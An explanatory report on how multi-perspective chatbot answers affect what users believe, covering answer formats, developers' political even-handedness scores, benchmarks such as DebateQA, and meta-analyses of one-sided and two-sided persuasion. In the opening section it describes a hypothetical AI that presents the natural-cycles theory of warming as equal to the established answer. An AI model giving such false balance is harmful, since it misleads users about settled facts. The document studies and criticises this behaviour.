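# How multi-perspective AI answers shift what users believe

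## What a multi-perspective answer is and how a change of belief is measured

A multi-perspective answer is an AI system's reply that states two or more competing views on a user's question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer political and moral questions this way, where a friend would probably just give an opinion. The format may inform people, but it may also push those who already disagree further apart, or leave their views unchanged and only make the chatbot look fair.

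Many people now put such questions to chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton group, reports that estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters word the question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on the day of the November 2026 midterms. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of US conversations in one week before the election. People were much more likely to want help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

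### Four formats

Whether a city should adopt rent control is partly a factual question (what happens to rents and to the supply of flats) and partly a question of values (how much a current tenant's security should count against the interests of someone still looking for a home). The question of whether humans cause present global warming has a known answer, which is yes.

An *answer without a verdict* states the views without rebutting or ranking any of them. On rent control, the AI system writes only that supporters want to protect tenants from sudden increases and that opponents expect landlords to build and repair less. On the cause of global warming, it uses the same format to write one paragraph on greenhouse gases and another on natural cycles, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject cannot tell from the text which is right.

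An *answer with a rebuttal* states an opposing view and then argues against it. On global warming, the system might mention that some people blame the sun, then explain that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. On rent control, it might present the case for a cap and then argue that a cap shrinks the supply of rental housing. It could equally have rebutted the case against a cap, so using this format here requires choosing which side to rebut when the facts alone do not settle that choice.

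A *weighted answer* states how much evidence or expert support each view has. On warming, it would say that nearly all climate scientists attribute the warming to human activity, on very strong evidence, and that a few dissent. On rent control, it has to weigh each part separately. There is good evidence that tenants who don't move pay less, decent evidence that some landlords take flats off the rental market, and more mixed evidence on new building, but no evidence can settle whose interests matter more.

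In a *staged debate*, AI personas who each hold one view argue with one another in front of the user. A tenants' organiser and a landlord might argue about rent control for six turns, three each. A climate scientist and a sceptic would also get three turns each, however much the evidence favours one side.

Real answers often mix these. A chatbot may list views for four paragraphs and then reveal a preference for one in the last line.

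### Why developers adopt them

One reason comes from research on *pluralistic alignment*, the idea that an AI system which serves people with different values should reflect those values instead of being trained towards a single set of preferences. The most direct way to do this is to set out the reasonable views side by side.

Developers also have their own standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of "political even-handedness", which means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. By that standard, Claude would present several views on rent control but give one answer on warming.

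To test this, Anthropic sends a model pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as a request to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for its Republican rival. The test has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics. A second AI model grades whether both prompts got equally good help (even-handedness), whether the responses acknowledge counterarguments (opposing perspectives), and whether the model refused. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. But only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's responses acknowledged an opposing view.

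Those two numbers are compatible because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a partisan joke, and a model that writes two equally good one-sided essays counts as even-handed by this measure. Even-handedness is a property of a *pair* of answers that two different users would see, whereas a multi-perspective answer shows both views to the same user. A high even-handedness score is therefore weak evidence that a model gives multi-perspective answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from one-sided tasks, namely requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something.

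Later that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The company's October even-handedness score for Opus 5.5 and two smaller models is 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The editorial found no stated number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that run.

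*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grades single answers to about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". An AI grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, refusing without good reason, and *asymmetric coverage*. Asymmetric coverage, the fault closest to the subject of this report, means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user did not ask for just one. The definition doesn't specify who decides which viewpoints are legitimate, which is the main difficulty on global warming. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, OpenAI's older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3) at worst, and GPT-5's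 bias was about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults that remained.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy, which gave every developer hoping to sell to the government a commercial reason to look balanced. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, quotes the order's demand that chatbots be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", a phrase that made Democrats fear a tilt to the right. Anthropic published its even-handedness test that November, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the testing, since Anthropic had reported political bias assessments since February 2025.

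### Scores for texts

In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it wants responses that help people "reach their own conclusions". The accompanying scores, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, come from automated grading of text, so they don't measure whether the responses have that effect on people.

The clearest example of a text measure is *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each question, the researchers used GPT-4 to draw several points of view from documents on websites they considered trustworthy, and to expand each into a "partial answer" that argues only from that view. Human annotators then removed the poor ones.

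Their first metric, *perspective diversity*, estimates how much of those partial answers a chatbot's reply already contains. A small language model receives the reply with the instruction to restate it, and the researchers compute how well that small model then predicts each partial answer. The measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})\right)$$

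Here $X$ is the chatbot's reply plus the instruction, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the words (strictly, word pieces) of the partial answer $Y$. A perplexity of 3 means the small model's prediction at each step was about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely words. If the reply already covers the view, the partial answer is easier to predict and the perplexity is low, so lower is better. The score aggregates perplexity over all the partial answers. The second metric, *dispute awareness*, is another model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the reply indicates that the question is debatable.

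Among 12 models from 2024, GPT-4o had the best score for perspective diversity (3.07, where lower is better) and the tiny Qwen2 0.5B had the worst (6.56). GPT-4o's replies averaged 434 tokens, compared with 72 for Qwen2 0.5B. Longer replies generally scored better, which is unsurprising because the metric is based on what a reply contains. Nearly all the models acknowledged a dispute most of the time.

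Both metrics agree fairly well with human judgements of the same texts, but neither involves asking readers what they believe afterwards. Perspective diversity would also probably do little to distinguish the formats, because a reply that lists the natural-cycles theory of warming contains much of the same material as one that lists the theory and then refutes it. Xu and colleagues warn that a model could score well by listing many views on climate change while a user wrongly concludes that all of them are equally valid.

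Text scores also depend heavily on the test. Schaul put political questions to several models for the Washington Post. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a short summary of the Post article, reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its responses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of cases and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%. Yet when researchers in Sweden had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced writing, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The two tests differed in country, task, scoring and answer length. The Post capped answers at 30 words, which makes it hard to present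 two sides fairly.

Surveys can measure how readers perceive an answer. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produces more neutral answers that more users trust. These findings don't show whether anyone's view of the issue changed. In a University of Washington experiment, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with the help of a liberal-biased, conservative-biased or ordinary version of ChatGPT. Compared with people who used the ordinary version, members of both parties who used a biased one leaned towards its bias.

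### What can change in a reader

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for rent control from 0 to 10, show them an AI answer, and ask again. The *average attitude* is the group's mean rating. *Individual change* is how far each person's rating moved and in which direction. The *spread of opinion* is how far apart the ratings are, usually measured by the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

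These three can come apart completely. Here are four readers with two imaginary answers, A and B:

| | Before | After answer A | After answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Reader 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Reader 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Reader 4 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| Average distance moved | – | 1 | 4 |

Before reading, the distances from the mean are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20 and average 5, so the SD is the square root of 5, or 2.24. After answer A, the distances are 4, 2, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 40 and average 10, so the SD is the square root of 10, or 3.16. Everyone has moved one point away from the mean, and the gap between the two opponents and the two supporters has grown from 4 points to 6. A study that reported only the mean would miss this change, which matters because some experiments have found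 that opinions spread further apart after conversations with AI. Answer B is less realistic, but it shows that the mean and SD can both stay the same even when everyone changes sides.

If researchers ask for opinions only once, after participants read the answer, they can compare the means and spreads of different groups but cannot tell whose opinion changed. Asking both before and after shows individual changes, but some of these are noise, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice even when nothing has happened in between. Researchers can estimate the noise by including a control group that reads something irrelevant.

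*Confidence* is how sure a reader is. Someone's support for rent control can stay at 4 while they go from certain to doubtful, and a rating of support alone would not show that change. *Knowledge* is whether the reader answers factual questions correctly, including questions about what the other side argues. *Trust* is how far the reader relies on the AI system, and it can rise even if knowledge does not.

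Whether a change in belief is good depends on the question. If a reader's support for rent control drops from 9 to 7, the reader has become more moderate, which isn't an error. The same drop in agreement that humans cause warming makes the reader less accurate, or at least less confident of something true.

### Effect sizes and intervals

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to common units. The commonest is $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation:

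$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If an AI answer raises average support for rent control by 0.5 points and the SD is 2.5, then $d = 0.2$. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When $d$ is 0.2, a randomly chosen person who read the answer has about a 56% chance of being more supportive than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the answer had no effect, that chance would be 50%.

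It helps to convert back whenever possible. The Princeton audit had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and off, and AI judges rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale. Personalisation added 0.12 standard deviations of difference between answers, which is roughly 0.1 points on that scale. The result was statistically solid and also tiny. (It concerns the slant of texts too, not of readers.)

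The other common measure, $r$, is a correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Anthropic used it to check its grader: the even-handedness scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to the various models correlated with GPT-5's at $r = 0.86$, so the two broadly agreed on which models did well. They could still differ on particular cases. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response seemed helpful but never engaged with the request, as Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records. In experiments with two groups of equal size, $r$ and $d$ carry the same information:

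$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

A $d$ of 0.2 is equivalent to an $r$ of about 0.1. The same effect looks half as big in $r$, so anyone comparing two papers should check which measure each one uses.

When the outcome is a yes or a no, studies usually report the change in percentage points. If support for rent control goes from 40% to 44% of readers, that is a rise of 4 percentage points, though it could also be reported as a 10% increase. This is a net change, so it could mean that 4 in every 100 readers switched to supporting rent control, or that 12 did and 8 switched the other way.

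Every such number is an estimate from a sample, and a 95% *confidence interval* gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with it. (More exactly, a method that produces such intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) In The Stochastic Parrot's own small test, a judge rated Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs, depending on the model. Thirty-four out of 36 is 94%, but with so few pairs the confidence interval runs from about 82% to 98%.

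A *prediction interval* answers a different question, and it comes up when researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis. Imagine that the pooled average effect of some format is $d = 0.10$, with a standard error (the uncertainty of that average) of 0.03. The confidence interval for the average is 0.10 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.04 to 0.16. That looks like a small but dependable benefit. Now suppose the true effect also varies from study to study, because the topics and audiences differ, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.20. The range in which the true effect of a *new*, similar study should fall is then roughly

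$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.03^2}$$

which is about −0.30 to 0.50. The average is positive almost for certain, and the next study could still find a real effect in the wrong direction. More studies would narrow the confidence interval towards nothing, while the prediction interval would stay wide, because the variation it describes is real. The same goes for an average of zero, such as the finding that two-sided messages persuade no better on average than one-sided ones: it may mean that the format never matters, or that it helps in some settings about as much as it hurts in others.

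## Two-sided messages, with and without rebuttal

Two-sided messages mention the opposing view, and one-sided messages ignore it. When researchers pooled about a hundred experiments comparing them, the reader's starting position made little difference to which kind worked better. It mattered more whether the two-sided message answered the objections it raised. These results differ from an earlier finding that writers on persuasion have often repeated as a rule. In 1949, Hovland and colleagues reported research on the war against Japan in which one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed, and two-sided messages worked better on people who didn't.

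### Three versions of a leaflet

A tenants' group that wants the city to cap rents might print a *one-sided* leaflet that reads, "Vote for the cap. It protects tenants from sudden increases and lets families stay near their schools."

A *nonrefutational two-sided* leaflet adds the sentence "Opponents say that landlords will build less" without explaining what the tenants' group thinks is wrong with this objection.

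A *refutational two-sided* leaflet adds the same objection and then argues against it: "But the cap exempts new buildings for 20 years, so developers have as much reason to build as before." The leaflet counts as refutational even if the rebuttal is weak.

All three leaflets end with the same voting recommendation. In a typical experiment, each participant reads one version and then reports a belief, attitude or intention. The researchers compare how far the groups lean towards the leaflet's conclusion.

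The refutational leaflet looks a lot like an AI answer with a rebuttal, and the nonrefutational one looks at first like an answer without a verdict.

### What the pooled experiments found

Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found that researchers had used "two-sided" both for messages that rebut opposing arguments (refutational) and for messages that mention them without rebuttal (nonrefutational). When he separated the two, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which were more persuasive than nonrefutational ones. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had found the same order in three replications with 17 different messages.

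Allen also tested two theories. He used the elaboration likelihood model, which concerns how much thought people give to a message, to predict that the best format would depend on whether the audience already favoured the conclusion. The data didn't fit that prediction. They fitted the *discounting hypothesis* better, which is that people give less weight to a message when they suspect its author of hiding the other side.

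In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis that looked at credibility as well as persuasion, and at consumer advertising separately from everything else:

| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational, not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
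| Refutational, advertising (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nonrefutational, advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

The top two rows matter most for political and scientific questions, and the benefit there seems to come from the rebuttal. An advertiser who admits a flaw without rebutting it gains credibility but doesn't sell the product any better.

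O'Keefe's conference paper *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones by $r = 0.08$ across 42 studies, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones by $r = 0.05$ across 65 studies. These effects are equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.16 and −0.10. On a 0-to-10 scale of support for rent control with a standard deviation of 2.5, adding a rebutted objection to the tenants' group's message would raise support by about 0.4 points, and adding an unanswered one would lower it by about 0.25. These effects are small but might matter to a campaign in a close vote.

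Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising was more favourable to two-sided messages. In it, two-sided advertisements made the source more credible, provoked fewer negative thoughts, and improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. The improvements in attitudes and intentions conflict with O'Keefe's finding of no persuasive difference for advertising. One possible reason is that Eisend included several effect sizes from the same participants, for instance when a study had measured attitude in two ways, so some experiments counted more than once. This gives extra weight to studies with many measures and can make the average look more certain than it is, though it doesn't make the average wrong. The disagreement hardly matters for topics like rent control or vaccines, because both results are about advertising.

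### An average of zero

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a message, such as with or without humour. For sidedness, they used O'Keefe's data from 1999, which contain 107 comparisons and 20,111 participants, and combined two-sided messages with and without rebuttal. The average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages was $r = -0.002$ (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.030), the closest to zero of the 30 averages.

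Some of this is just arithmetic. The 107 comparisons are the 42 refutational and 65 nonrefutational ones, and their averages almost exactly cancel:

$$\frac{42 \times 0.08 + 65 \times (-0.05)}{107} \approx 0.001$$

This sum ignores the extra weight that a meta-analysis gives to larger studies, so it doesn't come out at exactly −0.002. If researchers had run 65 refutational comparisons and 42 nonrefutational ones, the same sum would give about 0.03. The overall average therefore depends partly on which kind of message researchers studied more, and it doesn't show that mentioning the other side makes no difference.

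The prediction interval runs from $r = −0.277$ to $0.273$, or about −0.58 to 0.57 in $d$. On the rent-control scale, that is up to about 1.4 points in either direction. The largest *average* among the 30 choices was $r = 0.287$, for a sales technique that briefly confuses the customer before restating the offer. A new experiment on two-sided messages could plausibly find an effect nearly that big, and we can't tell from the average which direction it would go.

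An interval this wide implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 in $r$. If they follow a bell curve around zero, nearly half are larger than $r = 0.1$ (or $d = 0.2$) in either direction.

The difference between refutational and nonrefutational messages accounts for about a fifth of the variation in effects. The two averages are 0.13 apart and 39% of the comparisons are refutational, so the difference contributes a variance of about $0.39 \times 0.61 \times 0.13^2 = 0.004$, out of a total of $0.14^2 \approx 0.020$. The rest is variation within each type. If both types vary equally, the prediction interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.33 for refutational messages and −0.30 to 0.20 for nonrefutational ones. On these rough numbers, adding a rebutted objection would make a message less persuasive about one time in four, and adding an unanswered objection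 would make it more persuasive about one time in three.

The rest of the reanalysis gives similar results. The average for nonrefutational messages is again negative, but no lower than −0.049, the lowest average that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for any message choice under a single condition. When they looked at one condition at a time, such as a type of message or audience, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. They also tested pairs of conditions, including 28 pairs for sidedness. Only three of the 214 intervals for pairs across all message choices excluded zero, so at least 25 of the 28 for sidedness included it. Nobody has found a reliable rule of the form "rebut when the topic is X and the audience is Y".

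Small samples make single experiments hard to trust, though they don't explain the width. The sidedness comparisons averaged 188 participants each. Researchers need 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $r = 0.10$, and about 1,200 for $r = 0.08$.

The messages themselves are a more likely explanation. Most experiments in this field test one pair of texts, which O'Keefe and Hoeken liken to comparing one particular man with one particular woman and drawing conclusions about the sexes. A leaflet with a weak rebuttal and a leaflet with a strong one both count as refutational, but they are unlikely to work equally well. Because Allen and colleagues used 17 messages, their results are stronger evidence than their number of experiments suggests.

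All of these figures compare two messages with each other, so they don't measure how persuasive either message is. Suppose the one-sided leaflet raises average support for a cap by 2 points and the refutational leaflet raises it by 2.1. The difference is tiny, but both leaflets worked very well. If they raise support by 0 and 0.1 points, the difference is the same, but the leaflets had little or no effect. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a group that reads no leaflet, and O'Keefe and Hoeken deliberately left out meta-analyses that compared a message with no message.

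### Why a rebuttal might help

One explanation starts with *attributions of honesty*. A reader asks, perhaps without noticing, why the author wrote something. If a landlords' association says rent control is bad, the reader can attribute that to self-interest. If the association admits that tenants who stay put pay less under a cap, self-interest can't explain the admission, so the reader infers that the author is being honest. The reader may then find other claims in the same text more believable.

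The effect should be strongest where readers expect bias, and O'Keefe's results for advertising fit this well. People expect advertisements to praise the product, and unanswered admissions in advertisements raise credibility. Outside advertising, an unanswered admission brings no significant gain in credibility, which is hard to explain with the theory in its simplest form. Perhaps readers expect less bias from a speech or a health leaflet.

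Credibility also depends on perceived expertise, which a rebuttal might increase in a way that an admission can't. An author who raises the strongest objection and answers it seems to know the subject. That would explain why refutational messages gain credibility on non-advertising topics while nonrefutational messages do not, though it's impossible to tell from the pooled data whether readers were judging honesty or competence.

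Credibility is also not enough to persuade people. Nonrefutational advertisements are more credible than one-sided advertisements but sell no better. The obvious reason is that the admitted flaw still counts against the product. Someone who reads that a car is slow may trust the manufacturer more but want the car less.

Another explanation is that readers produce their own counterarguments. Someone who already believes that caps reduce building will think of this while reading the one-sided leaflet, and may spend the rest of it arguing back. A rebuttal answers the objection before it weakens the message much. Mentioning the objection without answering it reminds readers of it, or introduces it to those who had never thought of it. This explanation fits the difference between the two kinds of message. Eisend's finding that two-sided advertisements provoke fewer negative thoughts also supports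 it, although only for advertising.

But the counterargument explanation makes a further prediction, and the evidence for that one is poor. People who start out opposed to the conclusion, or who know a lot, should have more objections ready, so they should benefit more from a rebuttal than people who already agree. O'Keefe found that neither the audience's initial position nor its education had a substantial influence. Education is a crude stand-in for knowing the arguments about one particular issue, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but it does count against the simple version. (A rebuttal may also protect readers against an attack they meet later, which is a separate effect.)

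Some of the advantage of rebuttals may also come simply from extra evidence. A refutational message usually contains more argument for its conclusion than a one-sided message does, since the rebuttal is itself an argument. In the reanalysis by O'Keefe and Hoeken, messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less ($r = 0.225$), and this was one of only two message choices out of 30 whose prediction interval excluded zero (0.040 to 0.395). To test this explanation, researchers would have to give the one-sided message an additional supporting argument as long and as good as the rebuttal.

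### People with strong convictions

Most of this research measures agreement with a conclusion. Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, measured how open people said they were to the opposing view, which may come before agreement. They gave people messages that contradicted their attitudes, in one-sided and two-sided versions. The stronger the moral basis of someone's attitude, the more the two-sided version increased openness relative to the one-sided version. The pattern appeared both on a controversial issue that divides society fairly evenly and on a topic where most people agree. In a summary for the British Psychological Society, *People on opposite sides*, Young (2021) gives pheasant shooting, single-religion schools and abortion as examples of topics on which attitudes often have a moral basis.

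*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) reports three further studies, with 963 people, in which two-sided messages also made people with strong attitudes on relatively non-moral topics more open.

This is compatible with O'Keefe's finding that the audience hardly matters, because O'Keefe looked at which side the audience was on, whereas Xu and Petty looked at how strongly, or how morally, people held their view. The outcomes also differ. Xu and Petty found gains in self-reported openness but no corresponding changes in attitude. Openness might lead people to change their minds later, as Xu and Petty argue, or the ratings might mostly reflect that people like being treated with respect. Someone who is certain that abortion is wrong can rate a respectful message highly without changing that belief.

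For a chatbot meant to help people think rather than persuade them, openness is arguably a better outcome than agreement. But users saying they would consider the other side isn't good evidence that they have.

### From advocates to AI answers

It is tempting to apply this research directly to chatbots. Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. When an advocate argues for a conclusion, adding a rebutted objection makes the message slightly more persuasive on average, and adding an unanswered objection makes it slightly less persuasive.
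2. Readers respond to these structures in the same way when the text comes from an AI system.
3. An answer with a rebuttal has the structure of a refutational message, and an answer without a verdict has the structure of a nonrefutational message.
4. Therefore an answer with a rebuttal persuades slightly more than a one-sided AI answer, and an answer without a verdict persuades slightly less.

The claim about advocates is well supported for averages, but effects vary so widely within each type that we can infer little from it about any particular answer.

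*How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the one fairly direct test of whether readers respond to AI text in the same way. The 543 participants, adults on a Chinese research platform, first read a false claim that pregnant women should not have the flu vaccine. They then read a correction that either gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe (one-sided) or described common worries about the vaccine and then gave evidence against them (refutational). A label and logo attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source. Finally, participants rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right).

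| Labelled source | One-sided correction | Refutational correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 | 0.47 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 | 0.33 |

Overall, belief in the true statement averaged 5.65 after the refutational correction and 5.34 after the one-sided one. That is a $d$ of about 0.25, or an $r$ of about 0.12, a little above the old average of 0.08 and well within the range of earlier results. The advantage was largest for the chatbot, as one would expect if a rebuttal makes up for weak authority, but it did not differ significantly between the sources. With only about 90 people per cell, the experiment could neither reliably detect such a difference nor rule it out.

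The experiment supports the transfer of the refutational result, with some limits. It covered one topic, and participants read a fixed text under a chatbot's name rather than talking to the chatbot. Researchers didn't ask what people believed beforehand and had no group without a correction, so the result is again a comparison between two messages. The experiment also had no nonrefutational version, so it doesn't support the half of the argument about answers without a verdict.

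Xu, Yu and colleagues' evidence about why refutational corrections raised belief is weaker than it looks. They report that the corrections worked because people found them more persuasive, and statistically this pathway accounts for most of the effect (0.28 of 0.32 points). But they measured perceived persuasiveness with statements such as "The arguments in this message were convincing". People who come to believe a message will naturally say that its arguments were convincing, so the measure may largely be measuring belief again. Perceived persuasiveness also correlated with perceived credibility at 0.85, so it is difficult to tell which of them raised belief.

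Chatbot users also probably care more about the answer than experimental participants reading a leaflet do, because they asked the question themselves. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* explains that people who care about a topic scrutinise arguments more, which widens the gap in persuasiveness between good arguments and bad ones. If the same is true of chatbot users, the quality of a rebuttal should matter more in a chatbot's answer than in a leaflet, and its mere presence should matter less.

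The weakest premise is that multi-perspective AI answers match the format of two-sided messages. They match well when the answer includes a rebuttal. An AI answer that states the natural-cycles theory of global warming and then argues against it has a conclusion, so researchers can measure how far readers move towards it. Xu, Yu and colleagues tested almost exactly this kind of answer.

The tenants' leaflet with the unanswered objection is still written to win votes for the cap, and its other sentences all support the cap. Calling it "less persuasive" means that its readers end up less in favour of the cap than readers of the one-sided leaflet do. An AI answer that balances the arguments and gives no verdict has no conclusion for readers to accept, so it's unclear what "less persuasive" would mean for it.

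O'Keefe's explanation of the loss also depends on there being an advocate. In the 2002 paper, he argues that persuasion suffers because the advocate is, in effect, offering reasons against their own view. An AI system that takes no side on rent control has no case to undermine. The honesty mechanism needs an advocate too. Readers credit an admission because it goes against the author's interests, and listing the drawbacks of rent control doesn't go against a neutral chatbot's interests. Some users will see an advocate anyway, since many already perceive a left-leaning slant in popular models, and for them an unexpected point from the right might work like an admission. Experiments on leaflets can't establish whether it does, because that depends on users' trust in chatbots.

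Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left it out, by $r = 0.10$, and this held for educated and less educated readers and for readers on either side. This finding may not apply to an AI answer without a verdict, because the messages in those studies came from an advocate whose arguments all pointed to the conclusion, even when it was left unstated. An answer without a verdict also leaves an objection unanswered, but it is risky to add the two effects together and infer that the answer should persuade even less than a nonrefutational leaflet. As O'Keefe and Hoeken point out, nobody has shown that the effects of such features add up.

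To make the comparison meaningful, researchers can measure the answer without a verdict against two one-sided answers, one arguing for each side, instead of just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average support for a cap is 5 out of 10. An AI answer that argues only for the cap raises support to 5.6, one that argues only against it lowers support to 4.4, and the answer without a verdict leaves it at 5. The answer without a verdict is then "less persuasive" than each of the others by 0.6 points. This is the expected result of giving both sides equal space, and explaining it requires no theory of two-sided persuasion.

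The match improves as answers become less neutral. If a chatbot sets out both views on rent control and then says in its last line that a cap seems sensible, its answer is close to a nonrefutational leaflet, and the small average loss of persuasiveness is a reasonable first guess. A weighted answer, such as one saying that nearly all climate scientists attribute warming to human activity, is refutational if it explains why the few dissenters are probably wrong, and nonrefutational if it mentions the dissent without answering it.

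Even with the right comparisons, an average of 5 could mean that nobody's view changed, or that supporters and opponents of rent control each accepted the paragraph they liked and moved further apart. Experiments on advocates' messages can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the average movement towards a conclusion.

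## Opposing arguments side by side, with no verdict

An answer without a verdict leaves readers to draw their own conclusion, so its effect depends on how they respond to the opposing arguments. Political scientists studied this long before chatbots existed, mostly through research on *framing*. A frame emphasizes one of the considerations that bear on an issue. For example, someone can frame the same rent control policy as security for tenants or as a threat to new building. This research fits AI answers better than the leaflet experiments do, because the writer doesn't have to favor either side.

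### When competing frames cancel

Early framing experiments usually showed each participant a single frame, and opinions often moved a long way. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that in real politics people tend to hear both sides. One of their survey experiments asked about government spending on the poor. One group got a question that emphasised the chance to get ahead, another got one that emphasised higher taxes, and a third got both frames. Each frame pulled answers in its direction when shown alone. When people saw both, the effects largely cancelled out, and answers followed people's general political principles more closely.

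Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, describe a simple model that explains why this happens:

$$A = \sum_i v_i w_i$$

Here $A$ is someone's attitude, $v_i$ is how good the policy looks on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1. A frame works by changing the weights.

Suppose a reader scores a rent cap 9 out of 10 for tenants' security and 2 out of 10 for housing supply, and gives both equal weight. Their support is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. An answer that discusses only security might raise security's weight to 0.8 and support to 7.6, while one that discusses only supply might lower that weight to 0.2 and support to 3.4. An answer that makes both cases equally well leaves the weights equal and support at 5.5. A reader with different scores would have a different level of support after the same answer, which is one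 way a balanced text can leave people far apart.

The two frames cancel only if they are about equally strong. Chong and Druckman tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first asked a separate group of people how persuasive the frames were. For the growth proposal, the strong arguments were preserving open space (in favour) and higher housing costs (against). The weak arguments were building closer communities (in favour) and doubts about whether voters were competent to decide the question (against).

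Participants who saw two strong frames on opposite sides held opinions close to those of people who had seen no frame. When one frame was strong and the other weak, opinions moved towards the strong one, even if the weak one appeared more often. In some comparisons, adding a weak frame pushed opinion further towards the strong one. In the rent-control example, a weak supply argument might lower the weight on security only from 0.8 to 0.75, leaving support at 7.25.

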